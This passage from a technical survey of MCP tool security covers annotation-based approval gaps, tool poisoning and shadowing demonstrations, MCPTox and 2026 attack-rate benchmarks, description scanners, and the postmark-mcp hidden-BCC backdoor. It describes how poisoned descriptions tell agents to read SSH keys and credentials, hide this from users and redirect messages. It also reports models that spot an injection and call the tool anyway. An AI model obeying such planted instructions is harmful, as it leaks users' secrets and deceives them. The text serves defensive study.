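An annotation can remove a prompt in two of the 41 hosts. VS Code does not prompt for tools annotated as read-only. Codex CLI runs a tool without asking if it is annotated as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. The most common combination of annotations in the remote census meets both hosts' conditions.

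A destructive hint has even less effect. It made no difference on the path that the researchers traced in 39 of the 41 hosts, all except Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Some of the 39 prompt with or without the hint, and the others ignore it. Yao and colleagues confirmed this on running software, using a small test server whose delete tool had an annotation as its only safeguard. When asked to delete a note, the coding agent opencode and four development kits did so without prompting anyone, while Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialog. In the planted-instruction runs described earlier, all 180 extra deletions that models attempted on the annotation-only server went through.

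Tool authors have little reason to admit that a tool is destructive. Doing so changes almost nothing for the user, while declaring the tool read-only, truthfully or not, can remove a prompt in two widely used applications.

### If every host prompted unless a tool declared itself safe

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether the combination would force a human decision. It would not in 60.7% of the pairs involving the 25 applications. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they coded from documentation, lowers the figure to 47.5%, so the result depends a good deal on which applications are included.

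The server could itself ask the user for approval through elicitation, a feature that lets a server send a question for the host application to display. Few destructive tools use it, so even if every application displayed these questions, the share of pairs that run without approval would fall only to 56.7%. If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal because most applications do not display the questions.

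Changing the hosts works much better. If every host prompted for each tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, as the protocol's pessimistic defaults imply, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are annotated as safe and whose servers do not ask for confirmation. Some of those annotations may be careless, and others may be defensible, since the study counts sending a message as destructive and the schema arguably does not.

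The drawback is the rise in needless prompts described earlier, from 32.5% to 82.6% of the pairs of applications and harmless flagged tools. The increase is large because few of those harmless tools declare themselves safe. Honest tool authors would reduce it by annotating better, and this rule would give them a reason to, since each accurate hint would spare their users a prompt. Until then, many users would be approving harmless calls all day. The study measures whether users are prompted, not whether they read the prompt, so the real protection would probably be smaller than the fall to 5.4% suggests.

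The 5.4% also leaves out the many destructive tools that the filter missed, some of which also have annotations that label them safe. When Yao and colleagues add them, the unapproved share across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6% after the reform, compared with 77.3% before it.

### What a deceptive author could do with the same rule

All these figures assume that servers and hosts are honest. The study considers the danger that a model calls a destructive tool by mistake or because somebody planted an instruction in what it read. The reform would do a great deal against that danger, because the tool's author has no wish to hide what the tool does. The 5.4% is the rate at which authors in this sample happened to declare destructive tools safe, and it puts no limit on what an author could achieve by doing so on purpose.

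Suppose that a fraction $d$ of destructive tools comes from deceptive authors, who all declare their tools safe and never ask the user for confirmation. If the other authors go on as in the sample, the unapproved share after the reform would be

$$u = 0.054\,(1 - d) + d.$$

With $d = 0.1$, $u$ is about 14.9%. For the deceptive authors' own tools it is 100%.

The reform also makes a false declaration worth more. The study's list of applications shows how many of the 25 would run a destructive tool without a prompt, if the tool's server never asks the user itself:

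| What the tool declares | Today | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is destructive | 16 | 0 |
| Falsely, that it is read-only and non-destructive | 18 | 25 |

A false declaration now lets a tool avoid a prompt that it would face with no declaration in two applications, VS Code and Codex CLI. This count leaves out Qwen Code, whose classifier might or might not stop the call. After the reform, a false declaration would have this effect in all 25 applications, because each would prompt if the declaration were missing but accept a false one without prompting.

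Six applications (Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI) prompt users regardless of a tool's annotations. If they adopted the rule as applied in the counterfactual, their users would see fewer prompts but lose protection against dishonest servers. Adding the rule only to the 16 applications that have no approval step would avoid this. A deceptive author would gain nothing there, because the tool already runs without a prompt, and users would gain a check on every destructive tool that is honestly annotated.

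Yao and colleagues also suggest a stricter version that skips the prompt only for read-only tools. It would catch tools wrongly marked as non-destructive, but it would also prompt users more often. It would not stop a dishonest author, because a false `readOnlyHint` is as easy to write as a false `destructiveHint`. Both versions let the author's annotations lower a tool's risk class, which a description should never do, as argued in the previous section.

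### When somebody else vouches for the server

The Model Context Protocol maintainers concede that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They defend annotations for servers that the host has other reasons to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote them and can discipline anyone who mislabels a tool. It can therefore let annotations decide which calls need approval, which saves its staff many prompts. The maintainers regard annotations from a server installed from the open internet as informational at best.

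This argument answers Spahr-Summers' question, because the client relies on its knowledge of the server and the annotation only adds detail about each tool. But an honest author can still annotate a tool incorrectly. The destructive tools annotated as safe in Yao and colleagues' sample came from servers they presumed honest, and a company's own developers can make the same mistakes. The maintainers also suggest that a host could combine hints with other signals, for example by blocking open-world tools in a session that has already read private data. That rule would catch the file-search tool only if its author had declared it open-world.

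In *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, the software vendor Stacklok argues that users who install servers written by strangers would need somebody else to vet them. It proposes that a curated registry check each server's annotations against its source code, so that hosts could treat the annotations as verified. Annotations suit such a review better than descriptions do. The description "Search local files by name" is true of a tool that also uploads the query, so a reviewer would have to argue that the omission matters. A read-only annotation on a tool that deletes files is plainly false, and a registry could remove the tool for it.

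A listing in the official registry does not show that anyone has done this work. Of the 400 servers Afsar sampled, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, and the registry lists whatever each publisher declared about its server. A review against source code would also be hard to extend to remote servers, and by August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only as remote services. Even if such a service publishes its code, a reviewer cannot tell from the code whether the service is running that version. The review also takes considerable labour, as it did for Waghmare and Sufi's registry.

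For any guarantee that must hold even if a tool's author lies, the maintainers' post recommends network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. If a sandbox blocks outgoing connections, the file-search tool cannot upload the query, regardless of its annotations. Yao and colleagues found that VS Code already skips prompts for sandboxed servers as well as for tools marked read-only. The sandbox is the better reason to skip a prompt, provided its limits cover the harm in question, because the host enforces them and the tool's author cannot switch them off by changing a field.

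## Tool poisoning in Model Context Protocol servers

In tool poisoning, a tool's author puts instructions for the model in the tool's description. The tool's own code can be harmless, because the model does the damage with other tools it already has.

### An addition tool that collected private files

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a post published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents. Its researchers wrote a small MCP server and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. The server offered a tool whose code added two numbers, returned the sum and did nothing else.

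The schema also required a third argument, a free-text note. The description began with an ordinary sentence about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read two private files, copy their contents into the note and not mention this to the user. One file was Cursor's own MCP configuration, which typically stores credentials for other servers. The other was an SSH private key, which can give access to remote computers. When the researchers ran the tool, the agent read the files and passed their contents to the server.

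Cursor showed the user much less than the model saw. It asked for confirmation before running the tool, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out part of the arguments, including the key. A user who approved what looked like arithmetic would have leaked the key.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on its own installation with its own server and reported no real victim. Its post shows the outcome in screenshots but does not give the number of attempts, so it establishes that the attack could work on Cursor in April 2025 but not how often. The published function does nothing with the note, so an attacker whose server ran on the user's machine would have needed extra code to send the files elsewhere. If the server is remote, the files have already left the user's machine when the call arrives.

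### Descriptions that change how another server's tools behave

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with an addition tool. The addition tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. The agent sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. It did not mention the change, which showed only in the arguments of the email call. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The malicious tool's description can do this without the tool ever running.

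Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), posted six days later, combines shadowing with a change after approval. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server of their own, whose only tool returned a fact of the day. When the user installed the server, the tool's description was accurate and harmless. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to another number and include earlier conversations in them. Some hosts showed users the description at installation, but they did not tell users when it changed. (A host can guard against this by storing the approved description and comparing later versions with it.)

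The agent leaked the user's message history through a WhatsApp tool that the user had good reason to trust, without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool. Cursor and Claude Desktop both ask for confirmation before such a call, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the message field seemed to contain a short greeting, with the stolen history outside the visible part. This was also a test on the researchers' own set-up.

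A dialog that showed every argument in full would have given users a fair chance to catch all three attacks. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because that server only supplied text.

### What poisoning does to risk classes

The fact-of-the-day tool's code returns a sentence, so $r(C)$ is low, and a classifier that gives the tool the lowest risk level has rated the code correctly. The WhatsApp tool may also have the right class. The danger comes from combining the tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together and text from one server can change how it uses another server's tools. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the attacks, calls language models extremely vulnerable to "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it.

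Approval rules that assess one tool at a time can therefore miss a harmful sequence. Suppose a host lets the agent read files and do arithmetic freely but requires approval to send data. In the Cursor attack, the model reads a file and then passes the contents to the addition tool. Neither call looks like sending data, so the host doesn't ask the user for approval. The auditing system described earlier, which exempts local reads, has the same weakness if its designers classed the tool that sends the data out as harmless. A person classifying the tools by hand would probably notice the poisoned description, but only if it was already poisoned when they read it.

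If the risk classifier is a language model, the tool's author can also write text to influence it, such as a claim that somebody has already reviewed the tool and found it safe. Under the rule proposed earlier, such a claim cannot lower the class below $b$, the class based on independent evidence. But a review of the fact-of-the-day tool's code would give a low $b$. The class would rise only if a reader noticed the instructions in $D$, and those instructions can be aimed at that reader. If the classifier has no tools of its own, the worst it can do is return a wrong label.

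Comparing the description with the code may not help either. The fact-of-the-day tool returns a fact, as described, and has no undeclared side effect. The poisoned text makes false claims about how another server's tool must be used, but these extra claims do not violate Shi and colleagues' condition, which concerns effects. A reviewer might wonder why the addition tool requires a note that it never uses, but the fact-of-the-day tool has no such clue because it takes no arguments.

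### MCPTox and the models of 2025

*MCPTox* (August 2025) was the first large test of how often models obey poisoned descriptions. Its researchers took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers, added poisoned descriptions and generated 1,348 test cases. Each case was designed to cause harm through a legitimate tool, without the poisoned tool having to run. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings.

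The attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and least often against Qwen3-14b without reasoning (5.1%), and averaged about 37% across the 20 settings. More capable models were often easier to attack. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised the average success rate by 27.8 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following.

Attacks seldom failed because the model recognised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool directly, which could be dangerous if the tool's code were malicious.

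The most effective type of attack, with an average success rate of 46.7%, had the model call the tool the user wanted but with one argument altered. This is hard to catch with an approval prompt, since the user expects to see that call and has to spot a single wrong value.

The researchers also took attacks from InjecAgent, an older test set that plants instructions in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. A good score on tests that plant instructions in tool outputs is therefore no evidence that a model resists poisoned descriptions.

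### Models and frameworks in 2026

The 2025 rates are out of date for the best models, but not for all models in use. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). They ran every combination of model and scenario through 11 frameworks, which are development kits for building agents, and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

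Each agent was connected to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with tools for handling files and making web requests. The agent had access to a folder with a planted secret, and the user asked for something harmless. The attack counted as successful if the agent read the planted file, sent a call aimed at the attacker's address, or contacted a logging server that stood in for the attacker. The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a result.

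That figure is an average over very different models, and 19 of the 45 scenarios did not target the description field. In the scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli class as direct tool poisoning, the rate was 27.2%. The rate also depends on what counts as success. The logging server received a request in 742 runs (8.1%) and the planted secret in 255 (2.8%). The other successful runs were mostly calls to the malicious server's own tools, which in this experiment returned a dummy result and sent nothing. A real attacker's server could have kept whatever those calls contained, so 2.8% underestimates the danger.

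| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models in the test almost always resisted, and Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, Mistral Large 3 was twice as easy to attack as the older Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection in its output and then made the harmful call anyway.

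Some of the low rates may overstate how safe a model is. The scenarios come from published attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar ones. They also did not measure whether each model could complete the user's task when nothing was poisoned, so a model that struggles to use tools could look resistant. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 3.6% here but 70.9% in *MCPTox*. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but it shows that a model's rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

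The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the three exceptions had nothing to do with checking descriptions:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which happened to block the scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed.
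- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make the attacks more effective.

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' source code and found that each framework passes tool descriptions to the model without validating them. The 22.9% rate was therefore measured with no deliberate framework defence, and the study has no defended group for comparison.

They reported the problem in five submissions to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on the server's information unchanged, and the maintainers of the MCP development kit said that hosts should protect against changed tools by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that a connected server counts as trusted, which most clients also assume. The Cursor and WhatsApp demonstrations show that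 reviewing tool calls achieves little when the dialog hides the arguments.

A smaller comparison also suggests that newer models are only partly better at resisting these attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The paper compares how often two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, called a malicious tool. In three tests that relied on the wording of the description, the average rate was 13 to 18 points lower for the newer group. In another test, the average stayed at 36%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72%. When the attack exploited how pages register tools, the newer models still called the malicious tool in 94% to 100% of cases on average.

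### Scanners that search descriptions for instructions

A poisoned description contains text that an honest one would not need, so a program can look for that text. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that does this, ten days after the company's first post. MCP-Scan finds the servers listed in a host's configuration files, connects to each one and retrieves its tool descriptions. It then checks them with rules on the user's machine and with language models that the company runs.

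Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists what the scanner reports about tool descriptions:

- instructions aimed at the model, or text that interferes with what the agent is doing
- a reference to a tool from another server
- words that are common in attacks
- a change in the description since an earlier scan.

These checks fit the company's own demonstrations well because all the poisoned descriptions contain instructions to the model, and the email and WhatsApp descriptions also refer to another server's tool.

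By July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) had become the research division of the security company Snyk, which now offers the scanner as Agent Scan. The scanner also looks for dangerous combinations of tools, such as a tool that reads untrusted web pages together with one that reads private data and one that can publish. It therefore partly assesses the agent's tools as a set.

Scanning a server on the user's machine carries its own risk, because the scanner has to run the suspect program to get its tool descriptions. Snyk therefore asks the user to approve each launch and recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox.

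Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They tested it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It caught 20 scenarios (44.4%), all through the phrase check, and wrongly flagged nine harmless descriptions (7.2%). It missed some of the other 25 scenarios because their instructions were not in the description. The result applies to this pattern-matching scanner and does not show how well Snyk's performs.

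At that false-alarm rate, a user with 100 harmless tools would get about seven warnings, and a user who learns to dismiss them may also dismiss a real one. Six of the nine false alarms arose because a description mentioned another tool on the same server, such as a newer version of a file tool. MCP-Scan's rule covers only references to other servers' tools, so it should avoid most of these.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report better results for a scanner built by Workloft, a small software vendor. It caught all 20 poisoned tools that they planted and flagged none of the 42 real tools on their servers. This is weak evidence, because the vendor planted the test samples for its own scanner. Zero false alarms in 42 tools is also statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Alfred and Bob describe the scanner as a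 heuristic that a poisoned tool could still evade.

Stricter rules would also conflict with good practice. According to MCP-Scan's documentation, tools should not give the agent instructions. But Shi, Fu and colleagues propose adding more security guidance to descriptions, such as restrictions on when to use a tool, and this guidance is itself an instruction. A scanner therefore has to judge whose interests an instruction serves, which is much harder than detecting one.

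### Why a scanner passes an understated description

The tool that also uploads the user's query is described as "Search local files by name", which would pass all of these checks. The description contains no instruction, no encoded text and no reference to another tool, and it is under 30 characters. It never has to change, so comparing it with an earlier version would reveal nothing.

Poisoned text works only if it influences the model, so a good enough scanner could in principle find the cause of the harm in what the model reads. An understated description instead works by leaving something out, and the rest of its wording can be ordinary.

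| | Poisoned description | Understated description |
|---|---|---|
| How the text misleads | It contains instructions to the model | It leaves out an effect of the code |
| Where the harm happens | Usually in calls to other tools | In the tool's own code |
| Low risk class for the tool | May be correct | Wrong if the omitted effect is serious |
| Scanner that reads descriptions | Can find the instructions | Has nothing to find |
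| Comparison with the code | May find no mismatch | Can reveal the omitted effect |
| Approval dialog with full arguments | Can reveal the harmful call | Shows a normal call |
| Sandbox around the server | Does not stop harm done through other tools | Can block an upload |

Better models help with only one of the two problems. Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all the attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, but there is nothing for it to resist in the file-search tool's description. When a user asks for a file and the tool is described as a file search, calling it is the right decision given everything the model can see.

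One tool can combine both methods. CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026) notes that the compromise in the addition attack happens when the agent decides how to fill in the arguments, so the attacker does not need to alter the code. That holds for a remote server, which receives the files with the call. If the server runs on the user's machine and the attacker is elsewhere, something still has to send the files out. If the addition tool's own code sends them, it has an undeclared side effect, which a comparison with the description can again detect.

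## The postmark-mcp package: an honest description over changed code

In September 2025, an email tool on npm began sending its publisher hidden copies of its users' messages. The tool's description had been accurate until then, and the publisher did not change it. The harm came from one new line of code, without any text meant to steer the model.

### How the package appeared and disappeared

Postmark is a service companies use to send email from their own software. Its staff wrote an experimental MCP server and put the source code on GitHub. The repository dates from 5 June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. They did not publish the server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free for somebody else to use there.

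The main dates come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), from The Hacker News and from OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities:

- 15 September 2025: a publisher with no connection to Postmark puts the first version on npm, and a rapid series of working versions follows.
- 17 September: version 1.0.16 adds the line that copies emails. Version 1.0.18, the last, appears the same day.
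- 25 September: the package is no longer on npm.
- 26 September: OSV lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards.

Koi, a security company, found the new line after its automated monitoring flagged a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16 and its researchers read the code. They asked the publisher for an explanation. The publisher did not reply, but deleted the package. Existing installations kept working and copying emails until somebody uninstalled the package.

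Postmark said that it had not developed or authorised the package, that it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its email service was unaffected.

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18. When the `sendEmail` tool builds its request to Postmark, the new line puts a fixed address in the blind-copy field, where the other recipients cannot see it. Koi and several press reports say that the package copied every email, but a separate tool for sending emails from a stored template adds no copy.

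The tools' descriptions were honest, but the package's name and author field falsely suggested that it came from Postmark. The author field names a Postmark employee who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, created the genuine server. The publisher presumably copied that field along with the code.

### Estimates of the damage

Nobody has published a count of the copied emails, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark name no affected organisation. The figures usually repeated come from Koi, which calls them a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and treated those as 300 organisations. It then assumed each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day.

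The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. This is compatible with the weekly figure because the package was on npm for only about ten days, but a weekly rate makes it sound more established than it was. The total also includes downloads of the clean versions, and npm counts automated downloads by mirrors and security scanners. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that 20% were in use. At 2%, the same arithmetic gives 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

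Some press accounts changed the numbers further. Infosecurity Magazine refers to 15,000 users and reports 300 organisations, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* presents Koi's daily range as a total, although it warns that the true scope is unknown and may be smaller.

Accounts also differ on how long the copying lasted. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that the package forwarded emails for months. According to the published dates, the package was clean for two days and then malicious for about eight before it left npm, so it could not have forwarded emails for months before Koi's report. Koi's article may have caused the confusion, because it warns generally about tools that behave well for months before they turn malicious.

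Sources also disagree about who added the line. NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) describes the publisher's account as compromised, but it attributes every release to a single attacker-controlled account and gives no evidence of a takeover. Postmark describes one malicious actor who built trust and then added the line. Koi presents the publisher both as a reputable developer who turned on his users and as an impersonator who copied Postmark's code. An interval of only two days fits a plan better than a change of heart, though it does not prove that the attack was planned.

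### What a host would have seen

In the notation used earlier, $D$ stayed the same while $C$ changed. The `sendEmail` tool has no descriptive text. The model receives its name and eight input fields, including the recipient, subject and body, each with a short note. No field is for sending copies. Snyk compared version 1.0.18 with the clean version 1.0.15 and found only one notable difference, in the code that builds the request. A host would therefore have received the same name and fields from both versions.

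A description-only classifier would have assigned the same class before and after the code changed, because both versions were described as sending email. If the host had stored a hash of the approved description (a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text does), the hash would also have stayed the same. The version number that the server reported to the host didn't reveal the change either, because version 1.0.18 still reported itself as 1.0.0.

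The tool's risk class may have been high enough despite the hidden copy. The three-tier keyword scale described earlier puts outbound communication in its top tier, so the tool would belong there with or without the copy. On a finer scale, such as Li and colleagues' five levels, sending an email might count as L4 because nobody can undo it, while passing private correspondence to a stranger could reach L5. The difference would matter only if the host treated L4 and L5 differently.

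Many hosts would have sent the emails without asking for approval, and a host that did ask would have shown the user an ordinary call. In the attacks on Cursor and WhatsApp, a dialog that displayed every argument in full would have exposed the theft. The postmark-mcp server, however, added the hidden recipient after the user had approved the call, so the address was never among the arguments. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the new line told agents to add the copy, but the code shows that the server added it without involving the agents.

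The server also left the hidden copy out of the result it returned to the model after each email, which gave the message's identifier, recipient and subject. Its own log recorded only the same three details. Postmark counts hidden recipients towards its limit of 50 per message, so an email to 50 addresses should have failed, which is about the only symptom a user might have noticed.

Snyk advised users to run MCP-Scan, its scanner for poisoned descriptions, but acknowledged that this attack used a backdoor in the code, not a prompt. The scanner's description checks would have passed `sendEmail` for the same reasons as the file-search tool.

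### How the copy left the machine

Postmark's *Email API* lists the blind-copy address as an ordinary optional field of the request that sends an email, alongside the subject and the body. The malicious version sent its request to the same Postmark address as the clean version but also filled in this field, so Postmark's servers delivered the copy as part of the same request.

A monitor that logged the addresses the server contacted would therefore have recorded nothing new. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let the copy through, because the tool needs that connection to send email. This case is harder than that of the file-search tool, which a sandbox can cut off from the network because it has no legitimate reason to contact a remote server.

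Snyk also recommended blocking outgoing traffic to the publisher's domain. That alone would not have stopped an installed copy of the package, because the user's machine never had to contact the domain. Koi and others describe the emails as going to an external server, which could lead a defender to look for a suspicious connection that did not exist.

To catch the blind copy as it left, a monitor would have had to read the request and compare its recipients with those the model had supplied. Because the traffic is encrypted, this would have to happen inside the server's own process or at a proxy that can decrypt it. A fixed rule against blind copies would be simpler, and would work for this tool because its schema offers no way to request one.

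The account's email log is an easier place to look, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark all advised users to search it. It shows which messages the publisher received, but only after they have been sent.

### Comparing one version with the next

A reviewer comparing the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have immediately seen a fixed address at an unfamiliar domain added to the code that sends email. NopalCyber considers static analysis, which examines code without running it, ineffective here because the change is a single line. That is true of a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities or familiar malware, but such a small change makes comparing versions easier because there is so little to read.

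Koi's product looks for changes of this kind, and the company says it caught the line as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. Koi does not say when the alert fired or when a person examined it. The public report came eight days after the release. Koi's account is good evidence that a comparison can find such a line, but weaker evidence of how quickly or reliably its own system does so, partly because Koi sells the product.

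The method needs a clean version to compare against, and there would have been none if the publisher had included the line from the start. A reviewer could still have compared the package with Postmark's code on GitHub, but only after realising that the two were separate projects. The package's metadata gave no link to a source repository. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security report on version 1.0.9, flags this, along with the package's recent publication and the fact that few other public packages used it. A cautious user could have seen all of these signs before the publisher added the line, though they also apply to many harmless new packages.

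Comparing the description with the code would also have found the hidden recipient, but it would have found undeclared tracking as well. The code turns on tracking of whether recipients open an email and which links they click, and the description mentions neither. Snyk found no notable change besides the hidden recipient, so the clean version presumably did the same. By Shi and colleagues' definition, `sendEmail` therefore had undeclared side effects before anyone tampered with it. A checker that reports only whether a mismatch exists would have flagged both versions, and a user who had dismissed the warning about tracking would have had no new reason to worry.

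### Later malicious servers

Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use, and five days later it described another, a package whose `run_command` tool let an agent run commands on the user's computer. The tool worked as described, but from 30 September 2025 the package also gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and its description omitted this. Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* reports that installing the package was enough to trigger the attack, so no rule about approving tool calls could have prevented it.

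Straiker, another security company, found a clone of a genuine server for Oura ring health data. The clone installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Paganini (2026), in *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, reports that the attackers made up contributors to make the clone look credible. They falsely presented it as a normal project, and if it kept the original's description, as clones usually do, that description did not mention the theft.

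*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that changed its metadata as well. Its description was harmless at first, offering text formatting and summarising. After three tool calls, the server sent new metadata that directed the agent to look for passwords and access keys. This is tool poisoning through a change after approval, much as in the WhatsApp demonstration, but in an active campaign.

### What version pins and description hashes cover

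A user who approves a tool approves its description and code as they are at the time of approval, $(D_0, C_0)$. A later call uses $(D_t, C_t)$, and each available check compares only part of the pair.

Changes to a package that runs on the user's machine usually arrive as updates. Kaspersky's security publication Securelist describes an attacker who waits until users trust a server and update it automatically, then releases a version with a backdoor. The host's configuration often contains only a command that fetches the package by name. Postmark's setup instructions for its official server give such a command without a version number, so each new installation gets the latest version at the time.

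A user can pin a package by adding a version number to the command. Since npm does not let a publisher replace the contents of an existing version, pinning postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code, while pinning it at 1.0.18 would have kept the malicious code, even after the package was removed from npm.

Pinning a package does not pin its dependencies. The metadata of postmark-mcp lists five dependencies, each with a version range that accepts later releases. A malicious release of one of them, the library that sends the request to Postmark, could have added the same hidden copy while the pinned package stayed the same. To prevent this, the user needs a lockfile, which records the exact version and a hash of every dependency.

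With a remote server, the host stores only a web address, and the operator can replace the code behind it at any time without the user installing anything. The operator could also run different code for different users. The host has nothing to pin, and, as the postmark-mcp case shows, the version number a server reports may never change.

A description hash works for both kinds of server, but it covers only the text.

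| What changes after approval | Description hash | Pinned version |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a local package, as in postmark-mcp | Misses it | Keeps the old code |
| Code of a dependency | Misses it | Misses it without a lockfile |
| Description, in a new release of a local package | Detects it | Keeps the old description |
| Description, changed by code already installed | Detects it if the host checks again | Misses it |
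| Code of a remote server | Misses it | Not available |
| Description from a remote server | Detects it if the host checks again | Not available |

With the server Fogel describes, a host that computed the hash only at startup would have recorded the harmless text and missed the change after the third call. A scanner that lists a server's tools without calling any would also have seen only the harmless text. The host has to repeat the comparison whenever the server sends new text, and the hash has to cover everything the model receives, not just the tool descriptions.

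Pins and hashes also have drawbacks. A pinned version gets no security fixes, so somebody has to upgrade it eventually, and the upgrade is safe only if somebody has reviewed the changes. A description hash raises an alarm even when an honest author only corrects a spelling mistake.

One compromise is to refuse any release until it has been public for a set time. A ten-day wait would have kept out all the malicious versions of postmark-mcp, which appeared on 17 September and were gone by 25 September, but a seven-day wait would have let them in on the last day. Checkmarx reported the malicious release of the `run_command` package one day after it appeared, so a wait of a few days would probably have been enough there. Waiting protects users only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, and it also delays urgent fixes.

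Checking the publisher would also have helped with postmark-mcp. Postmark now publishes its official server on npm with its parent company's name as a prefix, which other publishers cannot use. But a genuine publisher can lose control of a package. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that in November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads itself between packages, compromised the MCP server published under the name of Postman, which makes software for developers. A user who had confirmed that the package came from Postman would still have installed code that steals access tokens.

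## Checking 19,200 tool descriptions against their code

Comparing the description with the code would have exposed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp. Shi and colleagues made this comparison for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, uses a language model to compare each tool's description with its code and report any mismatch. It flagged about one in nine of the tools that had descriptions.

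### Seven types of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues' condition for inconsistency, given earlier, covers functional mismatches and undeclared side effects. They divide functional mismatches into four types and undeclared side effects into three. In the table, $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ is again the claimed function, $\Phi_{\text{act}}$ is the actual one, and $e$ is an undeclared effect. The tool's description is "Search local files by name" unless the example gives another.

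| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | $\Phi_{\text{claim}} \subset \Phi_{\text{act}}$ | The tool also searches cloud storage and adds those results |
| Overclaimed functionality | $\Phi_{\text{act}} \subset \Phi_{\text{claim}}$ | "Search local and cloud files by name", but the code searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | $\Phi_{\text{claim}} \cap \Phi_{\text{act}} = \emptyset$ | The tool deletes the named file |
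| Ambiguous functionality | No single $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ | "Process local files", but the code only searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | $e$ costs more than a threshold $\tau$ | The tool indexes the whole disk before it searches |
| State mutation | $e$ changes something that persists | The tool gives every user full access to the folder it searches |
| Data leakage | $e$ sends sensitive data outside | The tool uploads the query to a remote server |

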